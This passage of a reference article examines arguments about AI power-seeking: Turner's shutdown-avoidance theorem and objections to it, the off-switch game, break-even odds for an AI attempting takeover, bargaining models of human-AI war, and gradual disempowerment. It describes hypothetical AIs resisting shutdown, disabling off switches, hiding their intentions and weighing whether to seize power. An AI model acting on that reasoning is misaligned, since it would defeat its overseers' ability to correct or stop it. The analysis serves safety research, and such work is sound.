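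They infer that designers might not be able to deactivate an agent that had begun to misbehave, because such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The last three words matter because the theorem is about which of its available options an agent would choose, and it leaves open whether avoiding shutdown would be one of them. In the example, the agent chooses a room and walks in, and its designers can't act. An AI on a guarded computer might have good reason to avoid shutdown but be unable to prevent it.

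An agent that preferred the rooms would try to avoid shutdown even with very little chance of success, as long as failure would leave it no worse off. If failure would leave it worse off, its choice would depend on the odds. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) makes a stronger claim, though still about what an agent would try to do. He argues that because most agents' goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction".

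### Objections to the theorem

Thorstad argues that the theorem supports the wrong part of the argument, a problem he calls premise shifting. The argument requires that AIs set out to gain enough power to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown matters only later, as a reply to the objection that we could turn such an AI off. An AI could also seek power in Turner's sense to help humanity or save the whales.

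He is right that there is a gap, but the theorem isn't limited to agents with dangerous goals. If it applied to real AIs, then an AI with a harmless goal might resist shutdown too, and people would have lost some control over it. That is still far short of humanity's disempowerment. One might argue that an AI would have to disarm people to make sure it stayed on. Thorstad replies, citing Gallow, that disempowering people could also close off some of the AI's options, for instance by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

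Thorstad also objects to how the theorem counts states. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the right-hand room has two, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 98 per cent of the shuffles. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would enter Dreamland and count sheep forever. People could then protect themselves from dangerous AIs by telling them about Dreamland.

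Thorstad has some sympathy with the natural reply that an intelligent agent would notice that one sheep is much like another and treat Dreamland as a single state. But he points out that anyone who gives this reply abandons the method of counting states. If splitting shutdown into 98 states makes no difference to a real agent, then we can't learn much about that agent from shutdown being only one state either.

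Someone defending the theorem could say that for nearly any goal people would give an AI, being off is one outcome, while the world outside contains many. An AI that wants paperclips cares which factory it runs, but not which sheep it counts. This is plausible, but it assumes something about which goals AIs will have, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need hardly any such assumptions.

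Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, whatever it would do if those values were shuffled among its options. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffles in which he commits a crime, without making him much more likely to commit one. Similarly, if developers train an AI towards particular goals, the number of other goals it might have had is a poor guide to its behaviour.

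Turner and his co-authors accept part of this. In a footnote to a version of the paper in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, they add that a reward function sometimes roughly describes a trained agent's goals, as when an agent is rewarded for winning at chess, but sometimes doesn't. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) also grant that trained agents may be far from optimal. They extend the result to decision-makers that are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect them from one outcome to another.

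With this extension, the argument no longer needs a perfect agent, but it still relies on counting possible settings, and developers don't choose settings at random. If they can train an AI to have exactly the goal they want, the count hardly matters. It matters more if many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, because then developers can't tell which goal the AI has.

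### What random desires would lead to

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires might be random, and asks how it would then behave. His imaginary agent, Sia, likes or dislikes each possible outcome to some degree. He assumes that we have no reason to expect her to like one outcome more than another, and that learning how she feels about one tells us nothing about the rest. Sia can also care about how an outcome comes about. For example, an agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might not want to stop to turn people into computer parts.

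If Sia has two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is exterminating humanity and the other is dancing. She shows some biases when she has more options or has to make several choices in a row.

One is a preference for leaving less to chance. If an option has only one possible result, that result may be one Sia loves or one she hates. If an option could have many different results, her likes and dislikes partly cancel out. When four outcomes are equally likely, the option's value to her typically varies only half as much as that of a sure thing. The sure thing is therefore more often her best option, and also more often her worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, the probabilities that Sia chooses each of three options are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

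She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she will soon choose between A and B, and will certainly choose A if she changes her desires now. If she keeps them, she can choose whichever she likes better. There are then three possible results: she changes her desires and gets A, keeps them and gets A, or keeps them and gets B. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires with a probability of two in three.

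Finally, Sia tends to make choices that leave her more choices later. For example, she might be offered ten prizes, one a day, in a game that ends when she takes one. The first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will usually wait.

The last of these biases resembles Turner and colleagues' theorem, but Gallow shows that it isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six but lets her choose again if she lives. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play, because that path leads to more choices. Of the items on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds a bias only towards keeping one's desires, and none towards resources, technology or better thinking.

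Even if Sia is biased towards a choice, that choice may still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligence.

### Goals that take time

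But random desires may be the wrong test. Gallow thinks it reasonable to suppose that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something picked at random. Companies train AIs to finish jobs, some of which take months. An AI that wants to finish a long job usually has a reason to keep running until the job is done, and will often find extra computing power useful. Real AIs could therefore share more instrumental goals than Sia's case suggests. This argument depends on an assumption about what AIs will want, and Thorstad and Gallow both think any such argument needs one.

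An AI with a long job still might not resist shutdown. In 2017 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed the off-switch game, in which an AI is unsure what people want. Suppose its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20. Going ahead is worth −5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI lets someone who knows the plan's value decide, that person will allow a good plan and switch the AI off before a bad one, so deferring is worth 5 on average. But if the AI is already certain that the plan is worth 10, it expects to gain nothing by deferring, and it could lose the 10 if the person switches it off.

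An AI can also have an instrumental reason to resist shutdown that is too weak to act on. Suppose an AI is sure of its goal and thinks there is one chance in a thousand that its owners will switch it off before it finishes. Disabling the switch would raise its chance of finishing by at most 0.1 percentage points. If there is also a one per cent chance that the owners would catch it and shut it down for good, it does better to leave the switch alone. An AI whose owners plan to replace it next week has far more to gain from disabling the switch, so the same risk would be worth taking.

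## When would an AI that might fail still try to take power?

An AI that considers disabling its off switch has to compare what it might gain with what it might lose. The same is true if it considers taking over the world, but the possible gains and losses are much larger.

### The break-even chance

Suppose that, by the AI's own standards, success would be worth W, failure L, and its best peaceful alternative C. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pW + (1 − p)L on average. This is more than C when p is greater than

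p* = (C − L) / (W − L)

For the client who could settle her $100,000 claim for $40,000, the threshold is 40 per cent.

Suppose an AI values a failed attempt to take power at 0 and a successful one at 100 (the scale is arbitrary). If it gets most of what it wants by working for people, it might value that arrangement at 60, and an attempt would serve its goal only if the chance of success were above 60 per cent. If its owners are about to replace it with a system that has other goals, continuing to cooperate might be worth only 5 to it, and any chance above 5 per cent would be enough.

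Some goals lower the threshold much further. Suppose a paperclip maximiser values every extra paperclip as much as the last, and could make a million in a peaceful factory job or 10^30 after a successful takeover. At a gram each, 10^30 paperclips would weigh about half as much as Jupiter. If failure means no paperclips, the threshold is 10^6 / 10^30, or 10^−24, the same as the chance of winning a one-in-a-hundred-million lottery three times in a row.

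Now suppose the AI values each tenfold increase equally, so that going from ten paperclips to a hundred is worth as much to it as going from one million to ten million. The takeover is then worth 30, the factory job 6, and a failure that leaves it with a single paperclip 0. The threshold rises to 20 per cent, although the numbers of paperclips are almost the same as before. An AI that wants a million paperclips and no more has no reason to attempt a takeover at any odds, unless it is unsure that it has counted them correctly.

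The achievement premise matters least to explaining why an AI would try to take power when the AI's goal is insatiable. If a paperclip maximiser has a 2 per cent chance of winning rather than a 90 per cent chance, people are much safer, but the maximiser still has no reason to hold back. The premise matters most for AIs that are easily satisfied, since they would need to be nearly certain of success before trying. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that large amounts of power would serve many open-ended goals better than moderate amounts, and mentions the view that developers have strong incentives to build AIs with such goals. But an open-ended goal need not be insatiable in the sense that matters here. The AI that counts tenfold increases in paperclips also never has enough, yet it would still need a 20 per cent chance of success before trying.

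The figure of 10^−24 is also too low for any realistic case, because it is based on the AI getting exactly a million paperclips if it stays peaceful. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that people would eventually let the AI have half of Jupiter, it could expect 10^24 paperclips on average by staying peaceful, and the threshold would be one in a million. For an insatiable goal, the threshold is roughly the AI's chance of getting the same resources peacefully.

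An AI can also wait peacefully, so a low threshold for attacking doesn't imply an early attack. Karnofsky and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) both expect an AI to hide its intentions until it has a workable plan. An AI with a 2 per cent chance of success today and a 50 per cent chance next year would usually do better to wait.

An AI has more reason to wait if it is unlikely to be shut down in the meantime. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a threshold for confronting humans from how likely they are to shut the AI down, how much the confrontation itself would set the AI back, and how much the AI cares about later rewards. For example, suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 every month that it runs. If it defeats its owners, it runs forever, and if it fails, it gets nothing more. The table gives its threshold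 for confronting them.

| Value of a reward one month later | 1% risk of shutdown each month | 10% risk of shutdown each month |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of its value now | 50% | 9% |
| 90% of its value now | 92% | 53% |

For the top left figure, the rewards from running forever add up to 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100. If the AI complies, it also has a 1 per cent chance each month of no longer running, which reduces the total to 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. The patient AI will try to take power at lower odds of success because it has more future reward to lose by complying. If the confrontation reduced its total reward by 5, win or lose, the threshold would rise from 50 to 55 per cent.

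### Power as a range of lotteries

Nobody knows what W, L and C will be for an AI that doesn't exist yet. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much we could predict about an agent's choices without knowing its goals. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but places no limits on how it values outcomes.

He defines power in terms of lotteries. In decision theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The more lotteries an agent can choose from, the more power it has. For example, a car driver has more power over where they go than a train passenger because the driver can make many more destinations likely.

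Tarsney uses a random agent to represent ignorance about goals. Its values are drawn in a way that favours no outcome over another and rules out no pattern of values in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Tarsney then proves several results about what the agent would choose.

The simplest case is a choice between two situations, one of which offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. No agent does worse with the larger set, and some possible agents prefer each extra lottery to everything in the smaller set. So if indifferent agents toss a coin, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set.

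A stronger result applies when the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes. In one situation, the agent can give its favourite a 50 per cent chance, leaving 25 per cent for each of the others. In a second, it can give its favourite 80 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for each of the others. A random agent will choose the second situation with probability 1, whichever outcome is its favourite.

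The AI would even accept some risk of the worst outcome to move from the first situation to the second. If it values the three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the first situation is worth 0.625 to it and the second 0.85, so it would accept a risk of up to about 26 per cent.

Tarsney applies these results to several items on Bostrom's list. If an agent that survives could always do nothing, and so bring about whatever would have happened without it, then surviving leaves it every option that dying would, and usually more. Free information can't shrink the range of lotteries available to an agent either, since the agent can ignore it. The results also apply to resources such as money and computing power if they help with every possible goal, which Tarsney admits is an idealisation.

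Gallow objected that a suitable definition of power makes it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his results, though elementary, aren't quite tautologies. But he concedes that real choices will rarely if ever fit them exactly, because nearly every choice rules something out. For example, someone who becomes prime minister can no longer go to the shops unnoticed.

He therefore also compares situations that offer different outcomes. As in Turner and colleagues' theorem, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set of outcomes if it contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. If the larger set also extends beyond that copy on every side, the agent is more likely to choose it, but might not, because it might dislike every outcome in it.

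### Why no measure of power always predicts the choice

Tarsney proves that it is impossible to give every situation a score for power such that random agents would usually choose the situation with the higher score.

His proof works like a raffle with ten possible prizes, all equally likely. Before the draw, you may either remove one prize or make one prize three times as likely as each of the others. An easily pleased person would be happy with nine of the prizes but dreads the tenth, a live python. She removes the python and is certain to be happy. If she boosted another prize instead, she would still have one chance in twelve of getting the python. A man who is hard to please wants only the bicycle. Boosting it gives him three chances in twelve, while removing another prize gives him only one in nine.

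Neither choice gives more power in a sense that predicts what both people will do. Most random agents will remove a prize if most are easily pleased, or boost one if most are hard to please, and Tarsney's assumptions allow either case. To predict the choice, we need to know something about how agents get their values, which is close to what Thorstad and Gallow concluded with different arguments.

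The difficulty disappears if one of the options is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Someone who could pick any prize wouldn't care about removing or boosting. Absolute power is probably impossible, but expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts an AI's behaviour better when the AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The exceptions are AIs whose prospects are already very good without such power and AIs that would have to sacrifice a lot to seek it. In a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it is risky, the usefulness of power may be a poor guide to what AIs will do.

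This makes the achievement premise relevant to motives as well as to results. If the dominance reading is true of an AI, we can predict that it will be tempted to seek power even if we know very little about its goals, but if it might well lose, we need to know more about them. Tarsney says the most interesting calculation would be how often an agent would seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and a lot to lose by failing. He leaves this to future research because it requires assumptions about the distribution from which the agent's values are drawn.

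### How many random agents would gamble?

The following calculation is this reference's own. It uses the simplest assumption Tarsney mentions, that the utility of each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the agent doesn't try to take power, it gets one fixed outcome, the status quo. If it tries, it succeeds with probability p and gets whichever outcome it likes best. If it tries and fails, it gets a second fixed outcome.

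With three outcomes, there are six equally likely orders in which an agent could rank them, and they fall into these cases:

- In three of the six, the agent likes failure better than the status quo. It always tries, since it can only gain.
- In two, the status quo is its favourite outcome. It never tries.
- In one, the third outcome is its favourite, the status quo comes next and failure is last. It tries if p is above its threshold, p*.

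In the last case, the status quo is equally likely to lie anywhere between the worst outcome and the best. The threshold is therefore equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the chance that p exceeds it is p. The share of agents that try is

3/6 + (1/6) × p = 1/2 + p/6

With very many outcomes, the agent's favourite is almost certainly worth nearly 1. The agent tries to take power if p + (1 − p)F is greater than S, where p is the chance of success, F is the value of failure and S is the value of the status quo. S is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, so the chance that it is below a given number in that range equals that number. F averages one half, so the share of agents that try is p + (1 − p)/2, or (1 + p)/2. With n outcomes, the share is 1/2 + p(1/2 − 1/n).

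| Chance of success | 3 outcomes | 10 outcomes | Very many outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 51.7% | 54% | 55% |
| 50% | 58.3% | 70% | 75% |

Half the agents try even when they have almost no chance, because they prefer failure to the status quo. Nobody would expect half of all AIs to prefer being caught and shut down to carrying on. If we leave these agents out, the share that try is p(1 − 2/n), where p is the chance of success and n is the number of outcomes. That is a third of p with three outcomes and nearly p with very many. With a 1 per cent chance of success, at most about 1 per cent of the agents would then try.

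Even this result depends on how the values are drawn. Suppose failure is the worst of very many outcomes and worth about 0, while success is worth about 1. An agent would then try to take power if its chance of success exceeded the value it placed on the status quo. If we cube every utility, most of them move towards 0, and about 22 per cent of the agents would try with a 1 per cent chance of success. If we take cube roots instead, most outcomes are nearly as good as the best, and one agent in a million would try at the same odds. All of these distributions are consistent with Tarsney's notion of ignorance, so we can't use it to work out which figure to expect.

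The example also treats the status quo as an outcome like any other. Companies will try to build AIs that like their work, or at least act as if they do, and if they succeed, the status quo will have a high value. But an AI that wants to finish a job might regard being replaced as hardly better than a failed attempt to take power. The model also gives the agent only one chance to try, so it can't wait for better odds.

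### Weakness and contentment

A weaker AI is less likely to succeed if it tries to take power, and it also has less reason to try. According to a summary of Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), this makes AIs that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity less dangerous than an analysis of very powerful AIs would suggest. Whether an AI tries to take power depends on what it expects from cooperation compared with what it expects from successful aggression and from failure.

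The random agents show how large this double effect can be. If we exclude those that prefer failure and assume very many outcomes, half of the agents with a 50 per cent chance of success try to take power, so a quarter of all these agents take it. When the chance is 10 per cent, a tenth try and only 1 per cent take power. The effect is much weaker for insatiable agents, which try at nearly any odds.

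Shulman suggests two precautions in case nobody can build reliably safe AIs. People could build AIs whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by successful aggression. Suppose taking power is worth 100 to an AI, failing is worth 0, and its present situation is worth 5. If it has a 30 per cent chance of success, it tries. If people promise it something worth 40, it keeps cooperating, because it would now need a chance above 40 per cent to make trying worthwhile.

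But the promise has to be credible. If the AI thinks there is only an even chance that people will keep it, the offer is worth the average of 40 and 5, or 22.5, and the AI still tries to take power. If the AI becomes more capable and its chance of success rises to 50 per cent, even a promise it fully trusts won't be enough to deter it.

Carlsmith, whose six premises appeared earlier, writes in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) that he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his previous work. He sets out what else has to be true before an AI would seek power.

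To try to take power, an AI has to plan, carry out its plans consistently, and care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from more computing power but have no time to steal any.

Carlsmith then lists four things that determine whether seeking power makes sense for such an agent: how satisfied it is with its best peaceful option, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the means of getting it, and how much it dislikes failing. He illustrates them with an employee who thinks she has an even chance of stealing $10 million from her company and getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false name.

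If her normal life is worth 40 to her, the money 100 even on the run, and failure 0, her threshold is 40 per cent, so she steals. If lying and stealing bother her enough to take 20 off the value of the attempt, whether or not it succeeds, the threshold rises to (40 + 20) / 100, or 60 per cent, and she doesn't steal. She would also stay honest if she had no scruples but valued prison at −100 instead of 0, because the threshold would then be (40 + 100) / (100 + 100), or 70 per cent.

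An aversion to seizing power works like her scruples. For an AI that values success at 100, failure at 0 and its peaceful future at 5, an aversion worth 20 raises the threshold from 5 to 25 per cent. But the aversion has to be large compared with the prize. If the paperclip maximiser disliked taking over as much as losing 10^15 paperclips, its threshold would still be about 10^−15. To deter such an AI, the aversion would have to grow with the stakes or work as an absolute rule.

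Tarsney notes that if agents can have such aversions, no goal is certain to tempt every agent. He suspects that random agents might still be more likely to choose power, because if we know nothing about them, we have no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction. That is fair for random agents, but developers are trying to produce the aversion, so it is more useful to ask how often they succeed.

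Carlsmith thinks the older arguments could skip most of this because they focused on an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. If such an AI can take over very easily, it doesn't have to worry about failing. If it can also do so in many ways, it may find one that doesn't violate its scruples. For example, an AI that refuses to lie might take power using only true statements. It then only has to prefer ruling the world, even slightly, to its best alternative.

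Carlsmith points out that ease and variety of methods are separate advantages, though he expects them to go together. He also doubts that an AI could so easily find a way around its scruples if developers had real control over them. They could make it dislike manipulation, hacking, anything people would disapprove of, and taking over by any means, which would leave it few paths to power.

If the AI can't take over easily, he finds it much less clear that it would try. Several AIs might combine to improve their chances, but if their goals differ, they would have to share power. Suppose that success is worth 100 to an AI acting alone and 20 as one of five partners. If its peaceful alternative is worth 5, the chance of success it needs before trying rises from 5 to 25 per cent. A coalition is therefore worth joining only if it improves the odds enough to make up for the smaller share.

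Carlsmith compares the safeguards to the way societies prevent robbery. They make it difficult and also teach children that it is wrong, and neither measure has to work perfectly on its own. The comparison is reassuring only while the AI's options are limited. Carlsmith's best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence could easily get through today's best security. He hopes that earlier AIs will have improved security by then, but their help is useful only if they can be trusted.

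### Bargaining instead of fighting

People can improve an AI's peaceful alternative by offering it more. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein studies such offers using the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in political science. In this model, two sides dispute a pot of resources. If they fight, the winner takes the pot, but the war destroys part of it. Without a war, they could share that part too, so there is normally some division that both prefer to fighting.

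Suppose an AI would win a war against people with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of what the two sides are fighting over. Fighting is worth a share of p(1 − d) to the AI, so it won't accept a smaller share in a deal. People won't accept less than (1 − p)(1 − d), which leaves at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) for the AI. If the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the total, the AI will accept no less than 24 per cent, and people will give it up to 44 per cent. The difference between these two shares always equals the fraction that war would destroy.

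A guaranteed share of everything could therefore satisfy an insatiable AI, because the share grows with the amount at stake. A fixed offer of a million paperclips would mean almost nothing to it next to 10^30. But people would have to give up a lot to provide that share, and they might reasonably prefer not to build such an AI.

Goldstein is pessimistic. Countries go to war even though they could instead share what the war destroys, and he argues that the usual explanations for this apply especially strongly to AI.

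One reason bargaining could fail is that the sides disagree about who would win. If the AI and the humans each think they have a 70 per cent chance, and war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, each side will demand at least 56 per cent of it, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because nobody can turn test scores into a chance of victory, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. Both sides would also have a reason to bluff. Many people might assume that an AI could only be obedient, and so see no need to bargain with it.

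Another reason for war is that one side expects to become weaker. Suppose there are two rounds, each with a pot worth 1. The winner of a war in the first round takes both pots, but war destroys a fifth of whatever is at stake. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning now and will have a 95 per cent chance in the second round. If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 1.6, or 1.12. If they don't, the AI can give them at most the whole first pot, worth 1. In the second round it would need to offer them only what they could expect from fighting then, which is 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04. The total is 1.04, so they do better to fight now. The AI might promise them more later, but they couldn't make it keep the promise.

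An AI that foresees this has less reason to wait, because it might be attacked even if it stays peaceful. Some compromises would also change the balance of power. Goldstein gives the example of an AI that accepts an off switch and is then weaker in every later dispute.

Goldstein also argues that a war would be hard to limit. Countries at war often respect obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, because each side expects the other to do so. An AI may have no civilians or cities, and its computers may be in human cities. In his example, restraint is worth 0.4 to a side if both sides practise it and nothing if the other side doesn't. All-out war is worth 0.3 against a restrained opponent and 0.1 against an unrestrained one. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

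These problems make war possible, but they don't show that it is likely. The two sides can disagree quite a lot about who would win and still reach a deal. If war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, some division is acceptable to both unless their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 per cent. Goldstein also mentions research suggesting that rational parties may be able to bargain through a shift in power if it happens gradually. His model also requires AIs that can act together. He describes ways they might organise, but the doubt about alliances between AIs with different goals applies here as it did to Karnofsky's scenario.

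The bargaining model covers only AIs with roughly human-level power. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only a thousandth of what was at stake, the AI would need about 98.9 per cent of the total to stay peaceful, leaving people with at most 1.1 per cent. Goldstein compares conflicts this unequal to people stepping on anthills. Bargaining can therefore protect people from an AI that might lose, but it offers little protection from one to which the dominance reading applies.

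Among other remedies, Goldstein suggests better measurement of what AIs can do, limits on how fast they improve, and property rights that let them gain from trade. He also suggests giving them a territory, such as Antarctica. The last two could make peace more valuable to an AI, but they would also give it resources to fight with. They would make an attempt less likely only if they raised the AI's threshold for trying by more than they raised its chance of success.

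### Acting on a wrong estimate

An AI can only act on its own estimate of its chances, which may be wrong. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier essay by Carlsmith, assumes that an AI attempting a takeover has a realistic chance of success in its own view and judges its odds reasonably well, though he says we can relax these assumptions. Suppose an AI will attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is at least 60 per cent. If it believes the chance is 70 per cent, it will try even when the true chance is 20 per cent. If it believes the chance is 50 per cent, it won't try, even when the true chance is 90 per cent.

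Such mistakes needn't cancel out when there are many AIs. Suppose a hundred of them each have a true chance of 20 per cent and a threshold of 60. If all of them judged their chances correctly, none would try. If five overestimate badly, those five try. When their attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about two in three. Accurate estimates in the other ninety-five do nothing to prevent this, unless those AIs help to stop the attempts. (Failed attempts can also do a great deal of harm.)

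People can influence an AI's estimate of its chances of taking power, as well as the chances themselves. If they tell the AI about a strong defence, it may decide not to try, but it can also start looking for a way around the defence. A secret defence may stop an attempt, but it can't discourage the AI from making one.

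## Could people lose control to AI that cannot achieve whatever it wants?

People could lose control of their future even if no AI can achieve whatever it wants. They could lose it without being defeated, like a man who lets an adviser run his finances for twenty years and then finds that he no longer understands them and can't take them back. They could also lose it without anyone else gaining it, just as a family can lose its house in a fire without anyone else gaining a house.

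### Gaining power and losing it

Many people who write about AI takeover argue that AIs might gain great power, and assume that humans would then lose theirs. The philosopher Adam Bales examines this assumption in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He distinguishes the power to do things from power over people. A researcher who gets rich by curing cancer gains power to do things, but so do the patients she cures, and nobody has to lose. But if someone gains illegitimate power over you, you do lose.

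The money and computing power that AIs might seek as instrumental goals are mostly power to do things. Bales argues that humans wouldn't automatically lose power because AIs had gained this kind. They would lose it if, for example, the AIs took resources that people need or used their new power to control people. He separates three kinds of loss:

- Domination. AIs exercise illegitimate power over people, for instance by forcing them to work.
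- Incapacitation. People can no longer build good lives, perhaps because they can't get food or shelter.
- Disenfranchisement. Humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

People could lose their say in most of what civilisation becomes and still live well and govern themselves. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way.

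AIs may be likely to dominate people only if they are of middling strength. Weak AIs couldn't overpower people, and very strong ones might not need human labour or have reason to fear human anger. Bales doesn't know whether there is a "Goldilocks zone" in between, where AIs could dominate people and would gain from it. Even there, AIs might prefer trade to force, because people would fight back with whatever AIs they still controlled. Very strong AIs could still incapacitate people by taking the land and materials they need to live, but he thinks this is likely only if the AIs' goals are so broad that no amount of resources would be enough. He concludes that AIs would have to become extremely powerful to disempower people radically, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

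That conclusion is about AIs that actively seize power. Bales also mentions that AI could make the world so complex that people struggle to understand or shape it, but he sets this possibility aside. In such a world, people would lose power even if no AI tried to take it.

### Handing power over a piece at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control to AI without any sudden jump in its abilities. Societies serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though it is less obvious, that economies, states and cultures can't work without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more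 easily ignore them.

AI could remove the need for people's work and cooperation everywhere. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. If AIs did the work, most people would lose their wages and therefore their influence as customers. A company that had humans check every decision would lose business to one that didn't. A state with automated police wouldn't have to worry about officers refusing an order. Culture would also lose a safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its followers has usually died out with them, but AIs could keep spreading it after it had ruined the people who believed it.

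Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy government may not rescue people from a harmful economy, because the economy also influences the government. They give the example of tobacco companies, which spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public opinion. A rescue can also create a new weakness. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on the state just as it stops needing them.

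People could get richer even as they lose control. Suppose the income that people control starts at 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the part of the economy that AIs run starts at 1 and grows by 20 per cent. After 50 years, people's income has nearly tripled to 269, but the AI-run part has grown to about 9,100, so people's share of the total has fallen from 99 per cent to 3 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and in Bales's terms it is disenfranchisement. It becomes absolute disempowerment, which includes incapacitation, if the AI-run part bids up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

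The argument assumes that AIs will do nearly every job better or more cheaply than people, that anyone who holds back from using them will lose out to competitors, and that people won't manage to agree to stop. It doesn't require any AI to want power or win a contest. The first assumption is strong, but it is easier to accept than the assumption that AIs could defeat people, because it concerns work that people want done.

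*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, raises the question of who would own the AI-run part of the economy. If people own the AIs, that part belongs to them, however little work they do. Since only a minority own much, most people could still lose their influence, but the owners and top officials would keep theirs. The author therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few humans unless the AIs are misaligned, with goals that differ from those of the people they serve. He considers the disempowerment of all humans by aligned AIs about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, so he doubts that they would compete until they had lost everything.

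This is the strongest objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, though it offers little reassurance to people who don't own an AI company. Ownership also doesn't guarantee control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King can't decide how to spend what it collects. But English kings didn't lose their powers through gradual drift alone. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed. If the owners of AI resisted as he did, somebody or something would have to defeat them, so the argument would involve a contest after all.

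Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects much wider resistance. He complains that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the slide. He expects people to organise for and against AI, and thinks the expectation of very advanced AI may cause upheaval before it exists. Such conflict would make a smooth handover less likely, but it is unclear who would win. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that those who resist will fall behind. That is true of a single company, but a parliament can restrict all the companies in a country at once. Those companies might then fall behind competitors in other countries.

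People can hand over decisions without losing control. A patient who lets a surgeon decide where to cut is more likely to get what she wants. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar point about aligned AI, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. But the patient can change surgeons. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

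People might regain control if they noticed the loss in time. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond, with powerful AIs to help them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect a series of subtle losses until they have already given up their authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests one way this could happen. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with independent AIs. If the assistants distort their users' judgement but the teams still outperform people working alone, important work could drift away from human values even though a human approves all of it.

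### Many systems, none of them dominant

AIs that each want only a little could still use a lot together. In a footnote, Bales compares them to locusts, none of which can strip a field alone. If a billion agents each used one kilowatt of electricity, less than a kettle uses, together they would use about 1,000 gigawatts. That is more than a quarter of what the world generates, and none of the agents would have to be trying to take over anything.

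This argument assumes that there are many agents and that the limits on them are weak, but the agents don't need to cooperate or even know about each other. People own the power stations, so they can respond by raising the price of electricity or cutting the agents off. That should work as long as the people who benefit from the agents agree to it. Bales leaves the question open because the combined effects of many systems are hard to model.

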